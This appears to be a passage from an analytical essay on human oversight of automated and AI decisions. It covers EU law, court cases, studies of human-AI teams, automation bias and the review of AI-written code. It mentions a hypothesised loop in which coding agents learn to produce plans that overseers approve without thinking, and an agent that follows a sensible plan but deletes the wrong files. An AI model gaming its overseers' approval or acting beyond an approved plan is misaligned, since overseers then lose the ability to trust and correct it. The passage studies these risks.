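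Annex III treats fraud detection inconsistently. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when its purpose is to detect financial fraud. No other entry covers ordinary checks on card payments. According to William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, AI that assesses risk or sets prices in life and health insurance has no such exception. The European Commission counts a system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk, even if a case handler then takes over, because a flag can delay or suspend someone's benefits.

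| What the AI checks | GDPR Article 22 | Digital Services Act Article 20(6) | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and videos | Only if the effect is serious, such as losing an account that provides an income | Yes, for complaints | Not listed |
| Card payments | Probably not for one declined purchase | No | Not listed |
| Benefit claims | Yes | No | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Code and agents' commands | Rarely | No | Not listed, unless used to evaluate staff |

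The distinction between payments and benefits is sensible because false accusations in Michigan did much more harm than declined cards do in shops. But the AI Act, unlike Article 22, is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it might not have applied to the Michigan or Australian systems.

### What makes human involvement meaningful?

A company could get around Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every automated decision. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance revised in 2018, which requires the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the competence and authority to change the decision.

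The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in April 2023, after Uber had cut off four drivers whom its systems suspected of fraud. Uber argued that people had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted its account. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the appeal court found Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information or the authority to change the outcome. The court described the reviews as not much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

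The ruling is useful because the court examined what reviewers could actually do. By the same test, the Dutch officials who reviewed childcare claims without knowing why the model had flagged them would also have had trouble showing that their reviews were meaningful. But the court did not set a minimum time for each review or require Uber to show how often its reviewers disagreed with the software, so a reviewer with full information and authority could still approve everything.

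Even a decision that a person makes may depend too heavily on a machine. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Producing a fraud score that staff almost always follow could plausibly count too.

Article 22 may soon change. The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier to justify as necessary for a contract, even where a person could have made them. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that concluded this would have strengthened Uber's position. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its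 position on October 21. The European Parliament was still discussing the proposal in November, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

### Do people correct the machine?

Giving a person the power to overrule an AI doesn't ensure that the pair will make better decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

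Two of the experiments show why the average can mislead. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 69%. In the other, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 90%. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI. People who are worse at a task presumably can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

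The results are more encouraging for deepfake videos. *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022) found that people who saw a model's prediction were more accurate than people without it or the model alone. When the model was wrong, its prediction often made people less accurate because they over-relied on it, but following the advice was still worthwhile on average.

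Code reviewers often work alongside an AI too. In the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare AI-written and human-written code, an AI had also reviewed 81% of the AI-written pull requests that a person reviewed, and 46% of the human-written pull requests that a person reviewed. The figures don't show whether the person or the AI commented first. If people usually read the AI's comments before the code, they may look mainly where the AI has already looked and miss the bugs it missed.

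An operator should escalate cases where a person knows or can find out something that the AI can't. Escalating the cases where the AI is least confident won't help if people find those cases even harder than the AI does.

Appeals have an advantage because they bring in new information. A cardholder can confirm a payment, and an uploader can explain the context of a video. Uploaders won half of their YouTube appeals in the spring of 2020.

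An appeals process corrects only mistakes that somebody notices and has time to contest, which leaves out most of the problems the AI fails to flag. It works best alongside random audits, which can find mistakes that nobody has complained about.

### Auditing when almost everything is fine

On the imaginary platform, only about one passed item in 1,970 is harmful, and people are especially likely to overlook something that rare.

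Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything seem to give up looking sooner.

If a tired auditor overlooked 30% of the platform's 500 daily misses, the audit would count only about 350, and the AI checker's recall would appear to be 93% instead of 90%.

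Sampling risky items more heavily should help with this as well as save time. In the earlier example, about one in 120 items in the high-risk group is harmful, so the auditor would occasionally find one. The platform could also plant known harmful items to measure how many the auditor overlooks.

### Does the skill survive?

Bainbridge described an irony of automation in 1983. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle its failures, but handling failures takes skills that they used to maintain by doing that work.

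Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to coding agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim. If developers train agents on those approvals as a sign of good work, the agents will learn to produce plans that people approve without thinking, which would be another case of over-optimisation, with a tired user as the checker.

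It is a position paper with no new experiment, and the loop remains a hypothesis. Some of the evidence it cites is only loosely related. For example, reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with an LLM doesn't show that they became worse at catching errors.

The most relevant experiment on code is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks using an unfamiliar software library, and gave half an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% and the others 67%. The largest gap was on questions about debugging, which is the skill people need most when they check an AI's code. But the study measured how well people learned something new in a short session, so it doesn't show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have.

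Some evidence from medicine suggests that using AI can make people worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill, or become less attentive without the AI's help. However, the researchers did not randomly assign patients, and other changes, such as a heavier workload, could explain some of the fall.

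No comparable study seems to exist for content moderators or fraud analysts. A platform could run one cheaply by giving its moderators the same kind of test each year, without AI help, and comparing those who handle only escalated cases with those who still see ordinary posts. If the first group got worse, the platform could return some routine work to them.

### Who can stop the system?

Officials in Michigan and Australia could have switched off their faulty systems long before they did, but they lacked reliable measurements of the systems' mistakes, or a strong enough reason to act on them.

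Amsterdam handled this much better. In 2023 the city piloted Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, the pilot showed that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers at choosing applications and was biased against some groups, so the city abandoned it. Amsterdam had compared the model with caseworkers before depending on it, and a politician who could end the project saw the results.

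Switching off an AI system gets harder once the people who used to do the work have left. A platform that has dismissed its moderators can still switch off its AI, but without a fallback it must then publish everything unchecked or publish nothing. In practice it needs an option in between, such as an older version of the model or a temporary limit on uploads.

Coding agents are the easy case, because pausing one usually only delays its work. Claude Code's auto mode stops by itself after repeated refusals, so a person doesn't have to notice the problem first.

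### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame for failures in systems they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, had to work out what was wrong. They made serious mistakes, but relying on automation had also left them least prepared for this kind of situation.

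In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone and deserved some of the blame, but Uber had designed a job that required someone to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happened.

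An engineer who must approve dozens of AI-written changes a day could end up in a similar position. If a bad change takes down a service, the record will include the engineer's approval but not the fact that a manager allowed only two minutes to read the change. Naming an approver creates accountability only if that person could realistically have refused.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to spot an algorithm's mistakes and overrule it appropriately, but the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Requiring human oversight can therefore do harm, because it makes a faulty system seem safe enough to use and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

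Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The cases in this field give Green a good deal of support. Michigan's staff applied the same bad rule as the computer, and a court initially accepted Uber's human reviews. Green's criticism also seems to apply to the AI Act's approach to automation bias. *Remaining aware* of a bias doesn't necessarily reduce it, and *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on the companies that supply AI, the Act does too little about causes such as design and working conditions.

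But the Uber drivers ultimately won because Article 22 required human involvement and the court checked whether it was real. So a legal right to human review can be valuable even when most reviews are poor, if someone can test them. Green's demand for evidence before launch would make testing much easier, since drivers and benefit claimants wouldn't have to prove that reviews are poor one case at a time.

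### Who pays for reviewing AI-written code?

In software, the work of checking AI-written code often falls on people who had no say in whether to use AI. Of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. The researchers use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers inherit when a change arrives without a clear reason, proper testing or anyone prepared to maintain it.

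Reviewers also said they had to do more of the thinking themselves. In Rahman and colleagues' analysis of the same survey, 55.2% said reasoning through critical cases themselves was enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. They relied less on test coverage, which is reasonable if the same AI wrote both the code and its tests, but it makes each review slower.

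These are people's own accounts, and those annoyed by AI-written code may have been more likely to answer. GitHub records show a similar but less dramatic pattern. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Zhong et al.) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code. More rounds could mean worse code or more careful reviewers, and either would take more of reviewers' time.

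Newcomers may be worse off too. The same paper describes work by Afroz and colleagues, who combined interviews and a survey with data from 294 projects. They estimated that the acceptance rate for one-time contributors' changes was about 18% lower than it would have been without AI, although this depends on how well they predicted the rate without AI. Maintainers who are short of time may be turning away inexperienced people along with careless users of AI.

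Some projects have responded with rules. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects they examined. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Such rules move some of the work back to contributors, but a maintainer can't easily verify that contributors have read the code they submit.

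Accountability between colleagues is harder to replace. Rahman and colleagues describe research by Alami and colleagues, based on 16 interviews and simulated reviews in focus groups. It found that peer review spreads one programmer's responsibility across the team, and that using an LLM as the reviewer disrupts this. A colleague who approves a change accepts some responsibility for it and may have to help repair it, but an AI reviewer faces no consequences.

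### Making human review work better

Some designs do get people to think harder. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several with 199 people who were choosing how to make meals healthier with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, while others had to wait for its advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation with the advice did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason not to adopt them.

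Telling reviewers where code came from may also help. In a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, 28 students put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better when they knew an LLM had written the code. The much larger experiment by Singh and colleagues found no clear effect from such labels, so a label alone probably isn't enough.

Mitchell and colleagues list many other possible remedies, including breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. One of the most practical is to plant known errors among the items people review. If a moderator judges 200 posts a day and 2% are planted, the platform will have 100 test results after 25 working days. If the moderator catches 70 of the 100, their true catch rate is probably between about 60% and 78%. That is precise enough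 to show whether reviewers as a group are struggling, but not to rank two moderators whose scores differ by a few points.

Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could misuse. It would be fairer to use the results to change the workload before using them to judge individuals.

Another approach is to ask people to make fewer but more important decisions, such as whether to approve a plan. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person all the changes together.

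People who review only the large decisions can miss dangers in the small steps, though. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. But an agent can present a sensible plan and then delete the wrong files while carrying it out. A person could approve the plan, and an AI checker could then compare each command with it and escalate only those that depart from it.
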